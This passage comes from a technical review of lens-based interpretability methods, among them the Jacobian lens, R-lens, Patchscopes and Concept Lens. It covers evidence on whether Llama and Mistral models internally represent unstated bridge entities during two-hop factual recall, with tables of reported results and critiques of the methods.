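If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this becomes the logit lens again. In the two-coordinate example, J would swap the coordinates, so J(2, 0) = (0, 2) and the lens would output "Texas".

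Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. Suppose that slightly strengthening the model's representation of Texas raises the score of "Texas" by 1 in nine prompts out of ten, but in the tenth, which asks for a capital, raises the score of "Austin" by 1 instead. A Jacobian from the tenth prompt alone would map the representation to "Austin". The average gives 0.9 for "Texas" and 0.1 for "Austin", so the lens shows the state even on the prompt about capitals.

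Including later positions matters for a similar reason. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", but it may well appear a little later. According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues' tests show that versions of the Jacobian lens that use only the next token perform just slightly better than the logit lens, and that most of the gain comes from later tokens.

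Researchers estimate J with backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. One backward pass computes the derivatives of one coordinate of the last-layer state with respect to all earlier hidden states, which gives that coordinate's row of J for every layer. They repeat this for each coordinate, so a width of 4,096 requires 4,096 passes per prompt, or about 4.1 million for the 1,000 prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used. According to the review, far fewer prompts are enough. Ten gave nearly the same quality, and the review's own replication used 25 prompts of 128 tokens.

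The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both apply a matrix to the hidden state, but they can produce different words, as an invented example shows. Suppose the strength of Texas in a hidden state is always either 0 or 2, and a later layer adds 1 to the score of "Austin" whenever the strength exceeds 1. A straight line fitted across many prompts has a slope of 0.5, so at a strength of 2 it predicts the full 1-point increase for "Austin". The derivative is 0 at both strengths, because a tiny change in Texas doesn't cross the threshold. A method based on regression therefore attributes the later layer's effect to the earlier state, whereas the Jacobian leaves it out.

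The two approaches can also coincide. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the average Jacobian to the best linear readout through a result in the style of Stein's lemma. For a normally distributed quantity x with mean μ and variance σ², the lemma states that

E[f′(x)] = E[(x − μ)f(x)] / σ².

The left side is the average derivative and the right side is the regression slope, so for normally distributed hidden states, a least-squares lens and a Jacobian lens would be the same apart from the constant term. The presence of Texas is far from normally distributed because it is absent from almost every text and strong in a few, so the two lenses could disagree.

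### How much more does it read?

Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model. The two diverge in earlier layers, where the Jacobian lens still gives interpretable words, except in roughly the first third of the model, where it gives mostly noise. The logit lens captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, but somewhat less reliably.

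The Jacobian lens also outperforms the logit lens in replications on open models, but the gains vary. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, compares the two lenses on six sets of tests, using a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It scores each lens on how early, and across how many layers, the right word is readable. The Jacobian lens scored higher on all six, mainly because of the middle layers, though on poetry it scored only 0.039 against the logit lens's 0.031. Zahedi and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens could read a state in Gemma many layers earlier.

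*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked in Minerva-7B for words that the model represented but did not output. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found such words on 25 prompts, including four on which the logit lens did not, and the logit lens found none that the Jacobian lens missed. But there were only four disagreements, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour the same lens one time in eight. In the first 35% of the layers, six prompts favoured the Jacobian lens and four favoured the logit lens, a difference the paper treats as noise.

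In an informal replication on GPT-2 small, however, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The replication measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

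The logit lens is best at predicting the next token, and nostalgebraist introduced it on GPT-2. The choice of test does not fully explain the result, because the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, a task that should have suited it. But the replication did not test either lens on unstated entities. The result is a good reason to check the Jacobian lens on each new model before trusting it, but weak evidence about whether it would reveal an unstated entity such as Texas in Llama or Mistral.

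The early layers may also contain more than either lens shows. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) kept the Jacobian lens's formula but changed how gradients flow backwards through the model. They treat the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants, and split the gradient evenly where the MLP multiplies two branches together. These changes are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers.

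On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. Failing to find the country with one lens was therefore poor evidence that the hidden state lacked it. The R-lens did better than the Jacobian lens on all but the smallest models tested.

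Blank and colleagues also removed the bridge entity's direction from hidden states on 30 two-hop questions. In nearly every model, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing either of the other lenses' directions. They made this edit at the second-to-last token of the prompt, so the result does not show that the model needs "Japan" at layer 2 of "sushi", where the word could appear through simple association.

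The first layer at which an entity becomes readable depends on the lens as well as the model. For sushi, changing the lens moved it by 12 layers. If a researcher read Llama with one lens and Mistral with another, a 12-layer gap would not be evidence that the models differ.

A lens can also miss most of a representation while decoding the right word. Gurnee and colleagues used Claude's hidden states when it was asked about various concepts to build a vector for each one, then approximated each vector with 16 of the directions that their lens associates with tokens. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance, but that small part mattered for naming the concept. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among Claude's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. So two models could agree on the part that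 a lens can decode and differ in the rest, which may affect what they do with an entity besides name it.

### Reading names of several tokens

None of these lenses solves the problem of names that split into several tokens. For General Motors, the most they can show is "General".

Patchscopes, a 2024 method, avoids the vocabulary limit by having the model write out a description. A researcher copies a hidden state from the original prompt and substitutes it for a placeholder token in a second prompt, which might first list a few names with short descriptions. The model then continues the text, so its description can be many tokens long. The technique resembles activation patching, but it is used to put a state into words rather than to test how the state affects the original answer.

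However, a fluent description may come from what the model usually writes rather than from the inserted state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites a finding from *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) that familiar word associations can override the information in the state. If Llama and Mistral both described a state as "a large American company", part of the agreement could come from what language models usually write in that position.

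Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, developed a more controlled version called the Entity Lens. They take the hidden state at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and feed it into the model as if it were an input token. They follow it with a learned "task vector" that prompts the model to write the name. They train a separate task vector for each layer and leave the model's weights fixed.

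They tested the method on Pythia and Phi models, using names from a standard collection of news text in which 87% of the names have two or more tokens. The best model reproduced the exact name from the hidden state alone in up to 65% of cases, and middle layers worked best. Phi-2 reached 93% when it could also read the original text.

A control supports the idea that this ability is specific to names. When Morand and colleagues trained new task vectors to recover random three-token sequences, Phi-2 recovered only 9% without the text and 19% with it. Success also depended more on how often a name appears in text than on how many tokens it has. A comparison of Llama and Mistral would still face the earlier difficulty with famous entities, even if it solved the problem of split names.

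The Entity Lens learns from names that appear in the text, so these tests don't show how well it would find an unstated company at the answer position. The tests also slightly understate its performance because they require an exact match. If the text has "NYC" and the model writes "New York City", that counts as a failure.

Concept Lens, by contrast, targets unstated concepts directly. Gong and colleagues tested it on five models, two of them Llamas. In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth but can't show the full phrase.

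Concept Lens first generates candidates. It takes tokens from the Jacobian lens's ranking as possible first words and asks the model to complete each one, given the original prompt. It then builds a vector for each candidate C by putting it into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and continues with an unrelated fact about Paris. The vector is a weighted average of the hidden states in that continuation, minus their usual values:

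v(C) = Σ α(t) [h(t, C) − μ(t)].

The weights α(t) add up to 1, and μ(t) is the background at each position. After adjusting for the layer, the method scores each candidate by how closely v(C) and the original hidden state point in the same direction once the lens has transformed both. It scores vocabulary tokens the same way, so "black hole" and "black" can be ranked together.

The model has the prompt as input when it completes the candidates, so it could generate "black hole" from the description even if the hidden state did not contain it. The scoring step connects each candidate to the hidden state. To test the vectors, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and checked whether the resulting vector was closest to the original word's direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was closest for 99.0% of the words, compared with 66.0% when they averaged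 the two pieces.

The main test used 2,400 prompts, each requiring an unstated concept several tokens long. A prompt counted as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a middle range chosen in advance. The table shows the results for the two Llama models. It includes a version that uses the R-lens and an alternative called Template Lens, which compares hidden states with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts.

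| Model | Method | Candidates include the concept | Concept in top ten | In top ten when supplied as a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Concept Lens, Jacobian | 49.2% | 44.3% | 91.9% |
| | Concept Lens, R-lens | 63.6% | 61.9% | 95.9% |
| | Template Lens | 25.7% | 19.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Concept Lens, Jacobian | 56.4% | 46.5% | 83.3% |
| | Concept Lens, R-lens | 75.5% | 61.8% | 81.8% |
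| | Template Lens | 25.7% | 23.5% | 80.8% |

Most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the version with the Jacobian lens failed to place the concept in the top ten on 55.7% of prompts, but on only 8.1% when the researchers supplied the concept. A miss in the full test therefore does not mean the model failed to represent the concept. Gong and colleagues cannot be sure the model did represent it, however, since a model may reach an answer without the step a person would take.

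They also replaced one concept's vector with another's and checked the answer. With the Jacobian version, the new concept's answer entered the top ten in 45.5% of trials in Llama-3.1-8B and 60.2% in Llama-3.3-70B, versus 3.6% and 1.7% for random directions of the same size. These swaps show that the decoded concepts influence the answers in two Llama models, which decoding alone could not show.

The method's main advantage for comparing Llama and Mistral is that it could use complete names as targets in both models. Researchers would no longer have to exclude a company whose name takes one token in Llama 3 and three in Mistral, or score it by its first token alone. However, Gong and colleagues did not test a Mistral model, and the method would need a lens fitted to it.

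### Does a separate lens for each model make the comparison fairer?

Using the logit lens on both models looks fair because it involves no fitting, but it favours whichever model keeps its intermediate states closest to the output's directions. Suppose that Llama represented a concept at layer ℓ as h, while Mistral represented it as Qh, where Q is a rotation that its later layers undo. If J is Llama's average Jacobian, Mistral's would be JQᵀ, and

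JQᵀQh = Jh.

The Jacobian lens would give the same reading for both models, so fitting the lens separately to each model can remove a difference unrelated to which entities they represent.

But the fit depends on settings that vary between studies. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and measured effects on the last layer. The published files for the R-lens study, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, used 25 prompts, measured effects on the second-to-last layer and skipped the first four tokens, whose hidden states can be unusually large. In the GPT-2 replication, skipping the first 32 tokens instead of none improved the Jacobian lens's typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. If two models' lenses differed in that one setting, the resulting gap could be larger than any real difference between the models.

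The exact version of the model also matters because an average Jacobian is specific to one set of weights, as *U-Space* (2026) points out. Ni and Zou were studying an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but found that the public lens came from the base version, so they fitted their own. For Llama, they used an existing lens.

Even with the same fitting text, conditions can still differ between models. At the average rates for English given earlier, a 128-token passage covers about 504 characters in Llama 3 and 406 in Llama 2, so Llama 2's passages would contain about a fifth less text. Setting passage length in characters instead would equalise the text but give the models different numbers of positions to average over.

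It is still unclear how much these choices matter in practice. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can stand in for closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found little sign that the change affected its results. That check was exploratory, used a single random seed, and measured how models treat segments of a prompt rather than unstated entities.

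Fitted Jacobian lenses are easy to find for Llama, but none appears to be public for Mistral 7B. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models, offers lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. *jspace-lenses* provides one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 1,000 prompts. To save computation, *jspace-lenses* estimates J from 32 random combinations of coordinates instead of all 4,096 separately, which adds some random error.

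Fitting a new lens should take little compute. With 25 prompts it would take about 102,000 backward passes, and the invited review reports fitting a 397-billion-parameter model on four prompts in about an hour with eight high-end GPUs. It would be better to fit new lenses for both models, using the same text and settings, than to pair a new Mistral lens with an existing Llama one. The two models should also both be base models or both be instruction-tuned.

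Fitting each lens twice, on separate sets of prompts, would also show how much disagreement comes from the fit. If Llama and Mistral agree on whether "Texas" is readable for 88% of prompts, and two lenses fitted to the same Llama model agree on 90%, there is little difference between the models left to explain. If the two Llama lenses agree on 99%, the gap points to a real difference between the models or in how well the lens suits them. Running the logit lens on the same hidden states takes almost no extra compute and would show whether the conclusion depends on the fitted matrices.

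## Does the unstated region or company appear inside the models before the answer?

In Llama models, researchers can often decode the unstated entity near the words that describe it, usually at an earlier layer than the answer becomes readable at the end of the prompt. How often this works depends heavily on the kind of fact, and in some prompts the answer becomes readable first. Most of the evidence concerns countries, people and organisations rather than American states, and none of it comes from decoding a Mistral model.

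### Measuring recall of the bridge entity

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 on TwoHopFact, their dataset of 45,595 facts from the public database Wikidata, which they turned into 52 types of two-hop prompts. One type is about the mother of a song's singer, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

Their entity recall score applies the logit lens and keeps a single number:

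recall(ℓ) = log p(ℓ, t)[b].

Here b is the first token of the bridge entity's name, such as "Stevie", and t is the last token of the phrase that describes the entity. In many prompts t is also the entity position, but in "the country with Zagreb as its capital", t is "capital".

A single score is hard to interpret, so the researchers compared each prompt with an altered version. For a prompt containing "the singer of 'Superstition'", they changed either the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The prompt counted as a success if "Stevie" (for Stevie Wonder) scored higher with the original wording, which would happen half the time by chance.

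This test ignores the size of the difference. If the probability of "Stevie" were 0.002 with the original song and 0.0005 with the other one, the scores would be −6.2 and −7.6. This would count as a success, even though other words have nearly all the probability in both cases.

A second test checks whether recalling the entity affects the output. The matching one-hop prompt is "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and a model that reaches its answer through Stevie Wonder should complete both prompts in a similar way. If p₁ and p₂ are the next-word probabilities for the one-hop and two-hop prompts, their similarity is

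consistency = −½ [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)],

where H(q, p) = −Σ p(w) log q(w) is the cross-entropy. It is large when q gives little probability to words that are likely under p. Yang and colleagues then moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

h′ = h + α ∇recall(h).

The prompt passed if consistency began to rise as α increased from zero. The chance rate is again one half, and a test on a model with random weights confirmed this.

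The table gives the success rate at the best layer for each model.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| More recall makes the completions more similar | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The 71% for Llama 2 7B comes from layer 31, the last layer when counting from zero. At that layer the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction, so the figure partly measures whether the model predicts the name "Stevie Wonder" after "the singer of 'Superstition'". The comparison with another relation peaked at layer 20, so its figure of 63% is better evidence of recall inside the model.

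Larger models did better at the first hop but not at the second. Some of the improvement could come from taking the best layer, which favours deeper models.

In Llama 2 7B, both hops succeeded on 46% of prompts when the comparison used another entity and on 38% when it used another relation, against 25% by chance. These combined figures seem to add little to the separate success rates as evidence that the model takes both steps on the same prompts, because two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed on about 45% of prompts. This comparison is rough, since the two tests peak at different layers.

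### Which facts show it most clearly?

The results behind these averages varied widely by type of fact. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the first hop succeeded on 97%, 92% and 100% of prompts in the three models, in order of size. The second hop succeeded on 84%, 89% and 82%. This type has only 38 prompts, but all six rates are far above the 50% expected by chance.

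The closest match to finding a state from a city is finding a country from its capital. In the prompt "The national anthem of the country with Zagreb as its capital is named", the bridge entity is Croatia. Yang and colleagues report that both hops succeeded on 68%, 82% and 66% of prompts of this type in the three models when they compared different entities, and on 74%, 82% and 68% when they compared different relations. However, their example prompt for this result names a president instead of a capital, which is a different type in their dataset, so the figures may describe that type instead.

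Even if the label is right, linking a capital to its country is easier than linking Dallas to Texas, because text about Zagreb often mentions Croatia and the prompt uses the word "capital". None of the 52 types has an American state as the bridge entity.

Products and companies are better represented in the dataset. Four prompt types go from a video game to its developer and then to the developer's founder, headquarters city, headquarters country or stock exchange. They make up 10,520 prompts, 23% of the total. For example, the game *Strider* leads to Capcom, which is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Yang and colleagues chart the stock-exchange prompts layer by layer but don't state a peak, so the figure for capitals can't be compared with one for companies.

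Tracking only the first token is also a particular problem for these companies. For Blue Brain Games and General Interactive Co., for example, the score would probably track "Blue" and "General".

### Where does the entity become readable?

The recall score covers only one position. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) followed the bridge entity from the entity position to the answer position in four Llama models and two models from another open family, Pythia. For example, in the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They decoded the names with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt.

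The table covers prompts that each model answered correctly. The percentages show how often Patchscopes decoded the entity from at least one layer, and the layer numbers are averages of the first layer where it succeeded.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at entity position | Bridge entity at answer position | Answer at answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
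| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable at the entity position before the answer became readable at the end of the prompt, on average. The gap was about seven layers in Llama 2 7B and under four in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers.

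The order is less clear at the answer position alone. In three of the four Llama models, the answer became readable there slightly earlier, on average, than the bridge entity did. The averages cover different prompts, because each includes only those where decoding succeeded. Still, they give no reason to expect "Texas" to appear before "Austin" at the final "is", and "Dallas" is a better place to look for "Texas".

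Biran and colleagues also looked for information moving between the two positions. They blocked attention from the entity position to the answer position across seven layers at a time and checked whether the model stopped answering correctly. They also tried to decode the bridge entity at the answer position. At least one method detected relevant information moving on 78% to 90% of correctly answered prompts in the Llama models. On average, this movement first appeared between about a third and two fifths of the way through the layers.

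The researchers inserted the hidden state from each layer at every layer of the second prompt and generated three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, that gives 96 chances to name the entity from a single hidden state, and more than 3,000 for each position in the prompt. With so many chances, a common name could sometimes appear by accident, which would raise the percentages and make the first successful layer look too early.

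In Pythia, another model family given the same test, the order of events is the same as in Llama, but Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the entity position on about three quarters of prompts, compared with 46% to 63% in the Llama models. It also succeeded earlier, at a relative depth of about 0.15 instead of 0.19 to 0.34. Within the Llama family, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both averaged layer 8.9.

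Part of this difference could come from the prompts, since the researchers selected them separately for each model. The Pythia sets contain only 172 and 173 correctly answered prompts, which may involve more familiar facts. Still, the comparison shows that two model families can follow the same sequence but differ considerably in how often the entity is readable. The same could be true of Llama and Mistral.

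### When a model knows both facts but gives the wrong answer

A model can complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly and still fail when one prompt combines them. Biran and colleagues suggest that it sometimes identifies John Lennon so late that the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed to get from him to Yoko Ono.

The timing of the readings only partly supports this. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 11.9 on failed prompts, three layers later than on correct ones. In Llama 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers, and in Llama 2 13B the entity appeared slightly earlier on the failed prompts.

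Back-patching tests the explanation more directly. The researchers take a hidden state from a later layer and insert it at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the layers in between process it again. If those layers hold the missing knowledge, the answer may change from wrong to right.

This repaired 66% of the wrong answers in Pythia 6.9B, the highest rate for any model. Among the Llama models, it repaired 58% in Llama 3 70B and between 32% and 47% in the three smaller ones.

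A repair counted as successful if any combination of source and target layers produced the correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so the larger model had many more chances. The percentages measure how often a working combination existed, but a researcher would need to know the answer to identify it. They suggest that these models often have the necessary information in an unsuitable layer, though they do not show that every repaired failure occurred because the information appeared too late.

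*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found a further problem in Llama 2 7B, where the bridge entity can compete with the answer. Its prompts begin with the named entity, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold, and the bridge entity is Mozart's mother, Maria.

They first studied one-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" by tracing which parts of the model raise the score of the answer. They found four stages:

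1. At "Mozart", MLPs add information associated with him.
2. Attention at the same position extracts features from that information. The model has not yet reached the word "mother", so the features point to both Maria and Leopold.
3. At "mother" and the last token, MLPs in deeper layers process the extracted features together with the relation.
4. Attention and MLPs at these positions raise the score of "Maria".

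The first two stages happen mostly in layers 7 to 20, and the last two in layers 20 to 31.

The hidden states at "mother" are the same whether the prompt ends there or continues with "'s spouse is". In the upper layers, these states already favour "Maria". When the last token draws on them at about layer 28, only a few layers remain to identify Maria's husband. Those layers raise the score of "Leopold", but they may raise the score of "Maria" more.

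On 568 prompts about relatives, Llama 2 7B favoured the correct answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity 42.4% of the time. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the first relation and applied the second directly to the person named, as if answering with Mozart's own wife. The position of the first relation had more influence on the output when the model wrongly favoured the bridge entity. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

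A strong reading of the bridge entity is therefore not always a good sign. If "Texas" scored higher in Llama's upper layers than in Mistral's, Llama might be better at finding the state or more likely to answer "Texas" by mistake. Yu and colleagues also note that models are less accurate on prompts that begin with the entity, so the 42.4% may not apply to the Dallas prompt, where both relations come first.

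### When the answer becomes readable first

The results so far suggest that a model first finds the bridge entity and then uses it to find the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this order in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions that link up to four facts and two models, Llama 3 8B and the older open model GPT-J-6B. They used Patchscopes to record when the first bridge entity became readable at the entity position and when the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt.

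The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on questions where it got both the full question and each separate fact right. The last column includes only questions where the method decoded both entities.

| Facts to link | Bridge entity, average first layer | Answer, average first layer | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% of 185 |
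| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% of 116 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared on average more than five layers before the answer, which is consistent with Biran and colleagues' findings. But the answer appeared first on over a third of the questions, so a comparison of Llama and Mistral should record the order for each prompt, not only the average.

Some of the reversals may be noise, because Patchscopes can generate random text from early layers that happens to include a common country or city. Liu and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the 10% of outputs most similar to the original question. On four-hop questions, the answer still appeared earlier than the first bridge entity on average, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they ranked outputs across the whole dataset and to 0.8 when they ranked them within each question. The wrong-entity control that Ni and Zou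 used would also be useful.

Liu and colleagues explain the reversals with what they call a recall-and-extract account. Early layers recall many associated facts at once, at several positions in the prompt, and attention in deeper layers picks out what the question needs. The final probability is then a sum over possible routes:

P(answer) = Σ P(route) × P(answer | route).

One route to the answer goes through each bridge entity in turn, as in Dallas to Texas to Austin. Another retrieves the answer directly from the combination of words in the prompt. On this account, the first route is the most probable on simple questions, and other routes operate alongside it. Lindsey and colleagues found similar parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

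To test whether the early signal matters, they ran each question with random noise added to the named entity. They then inserted individual activations from that run into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the named entity. In Llama 3 8B, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker than at the entity.

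Although the answer sometimes becomes readable early in Llama 3 8B, that early signal seems to contribute little to the output. This is consistent with the model relying mainly on information from the named entity, but it doesn't show whether that information represents the bridge entity or leads directly to the answer.

### How a memorised link can imitate two-hop recall

A model that has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin can still produce readings in the expected order. "Texas" could become readable at "Dallas" because the model associates the two, and "Austin" could become readable later, at the end of the prompt, even if the model never used Texas to find Austin.

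This model would also pass the first-hop test of Yang and colleagues, because "Dallas" would raise the score of "Texas" more than a city in another state would. Their second test is harder to pass by accident, but it shows only that strengthening "Texas" can push the output in the right direction. The model's usual answer might still come from the direct link. Replacing Texas with California inside the model gives stronger evidence.

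With released models, researchers rarely know which links the training text contained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training small models from scratch on invented facts. They trained their main model, which had eight layers, on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities and 273,600 two-hop combinations, then tested it on combinations it had not seen.

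Early in training, the model had memorised the combinations, and the logit lens showed a substantial probability for the answer while the bridge entity was still unclear. After much more training, the model could answer new combinations, and the bridge entity appeared before the answer. The bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5 at the first relation, and the answer's probability began to rise at layer 6 at the second relation.

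The order of the readings therefore distinguished memorisation from two-step recall in this model. It is less reliable in Llama, where "Texas" can become readable through association alone. An answer that appears well before any sign of the bridge entity suggests a shortcut, but a shortcut is still possible when the bridge entity appears first.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model represented a bridge entity the same way when it came from different facts. In a two-hop query, they replaced the bridge entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from another fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. As the model became better at new combinations, it increasingly answered correctly after the replacement. It had come to represent the entity in a form that did not depend on how the query described it.

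Even then, the model failed when the second fact had appeared in training but never as the second step of a combination. A model might therefore know that Austin is the capital of Texas but fail to use that fact after finding Texas from Dallas. If released models behave similarly, Llama and Mistral could know the same two facts but differ in whether they combine them, depending on what each saw in training. This is an extrapolation from a much smaller model trained on artificial data.

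Biran and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from their natural prompts by testing each prompt with one part left out at a time. For the Dallas prompt, the shortened versions would be "The capital of the state is" and "The capital of Dallas is". If a model answered "Austin" to either, they would drop the prompt for that model. For Llama 2 7B, this removed about 11,400 of 82,020 prompts.

The filter could discard real examples of two-step recall, since a model might answer "Austin" to "The capital of Dallas is" because it first retrieves Texas. It could also fail to remove prompts answered from a memorised link if that link works only when the prompt contains the word "state". Because the filter depends on each model's answers, Llama and Mistral would end up with different sets of prompts unless researchers kept only those that passed for both.

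In a 2025 follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. A model is then less likely to have learned a direct link between the two.

By this standard, the Dallas prompt is a poor test. Small towns and little-known products would work better, if the models know the separate facts. For Mistral, researchers would again have to use public text to estimate which pairs appeared together in its training data.

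### What is known about Mistral?

Yu and colleagues tested the accuracy of five models, including Mistral 7B. They added a component called back attention to layer 6 of each model so that the layer could use hidden states from higher layers. Back attention serves a similar purpose to back-patching, but the model learns which states to use. The researchers trained only the new component.

| Model | Two-hop accuracy before | With back attention |
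|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B started with the same accuracy and improved by similar amounts. This is consistent with both models often finding the bridge entity too late to use it. But training the new component may also have taught the models how to handle this kind of question. Qwen2.5, from a third family, improved almost as much. The totals also do not show whether Mistral and Llama succeeded on the same prompts.

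The evidence that an unstated country or company appears inside the model before the answer is mostly about Llama. Yu and colleagues did not decode such bridge entities from Mistral, and no published study appears to have measured how often or at which layer they become readable there. Repeating the Patchscopes test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with only prompts that both models answer correctly, would allow a direct comparison.

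## Do facts become readable at the same depth in Llama and Mistral?

Researchers have compared Llama's and Mistral's answers layer by layer, though nobody appears to have decoded bridge entities from Mistral. With the logit lens, answers tend to become readable late in both models. One study found that they appear earlier in Mistral, at a mean relative depth of 82% compared with 92% in Llama, but much of that gap may come from how the study measured depth. Other studies found that both models go through the same stages in the same order, but don't give exact layers for each model.

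### The gap on 817 questions

Gao used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat plausible falsehoods. For each question, the study takes the first token of the correct answer, a, and finds the earliest layer at which the logit lens ranks it in the top ten:

first layer = min{ℓ : rank of a in W_U · norm(h(ℓ)) ≤ 10}.

If the token never enters the top ten before the final layer, Gao records that layer, which is 32 in both models. The late share in the table is the share of such questions. The third row is calculated from the other figures.

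| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean first layer | 29.4 (91.9%) | 26.3 (82.3%) |
| Late share | 71.0% | 27.1% |
| Mean first layer, late answers excluded | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Late share on a sentiment task | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Elsewhere in the paper the late shares are 70.4% and 26.8%, a difference of about five questions for Llama and two for Mistral.

The whole gap in mean depth between Llama and Mistral comes from the share of answers that count as layer 32, shown in the third row. In Llama, that share is 71.0%, which contributes 22.7 to the mean of 29.4. The other 29.0% of answers contribute the remaining 6.7, so their mean is 6.7/0.29, or about 23. The same calculation gives about 24 for Mistral. Answers that become readable before the final layer therefore do so slightly earlier in Llama, on average. The two averages cover different questions, so this doesn't show that Llama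 is faster.

An answer recorded as late may also be one that the model never predicts. The study records layer 32 even if the first token of the correct answer ranks 500th at the final layer. Gao describes late answers as "crystallizing" at the end of the model, but the published counts combine answers that reach the top ten at the final layer with those that never do. The second group could be large, because the models get most of the questions wrong. When they chose among listed answers to the same questions, Llama preferred the correct one only 19.0% of the time and Mistral only 20.4%.

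The sentiment task was meant to show that late readings are specific to facts. The models judged whether 200 short texts were positive or negative, and Gao notes that the late share fell in both. But the gap between the models did not shrink, measuring 44 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 47.5 on sentiment. So whatever makes Llama's answers look late probably isn't specific to factual knowledge. With only two possible answers, a figure near one half could even mean that one of the two words was rarely readable in Llama.

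### What the first token can show

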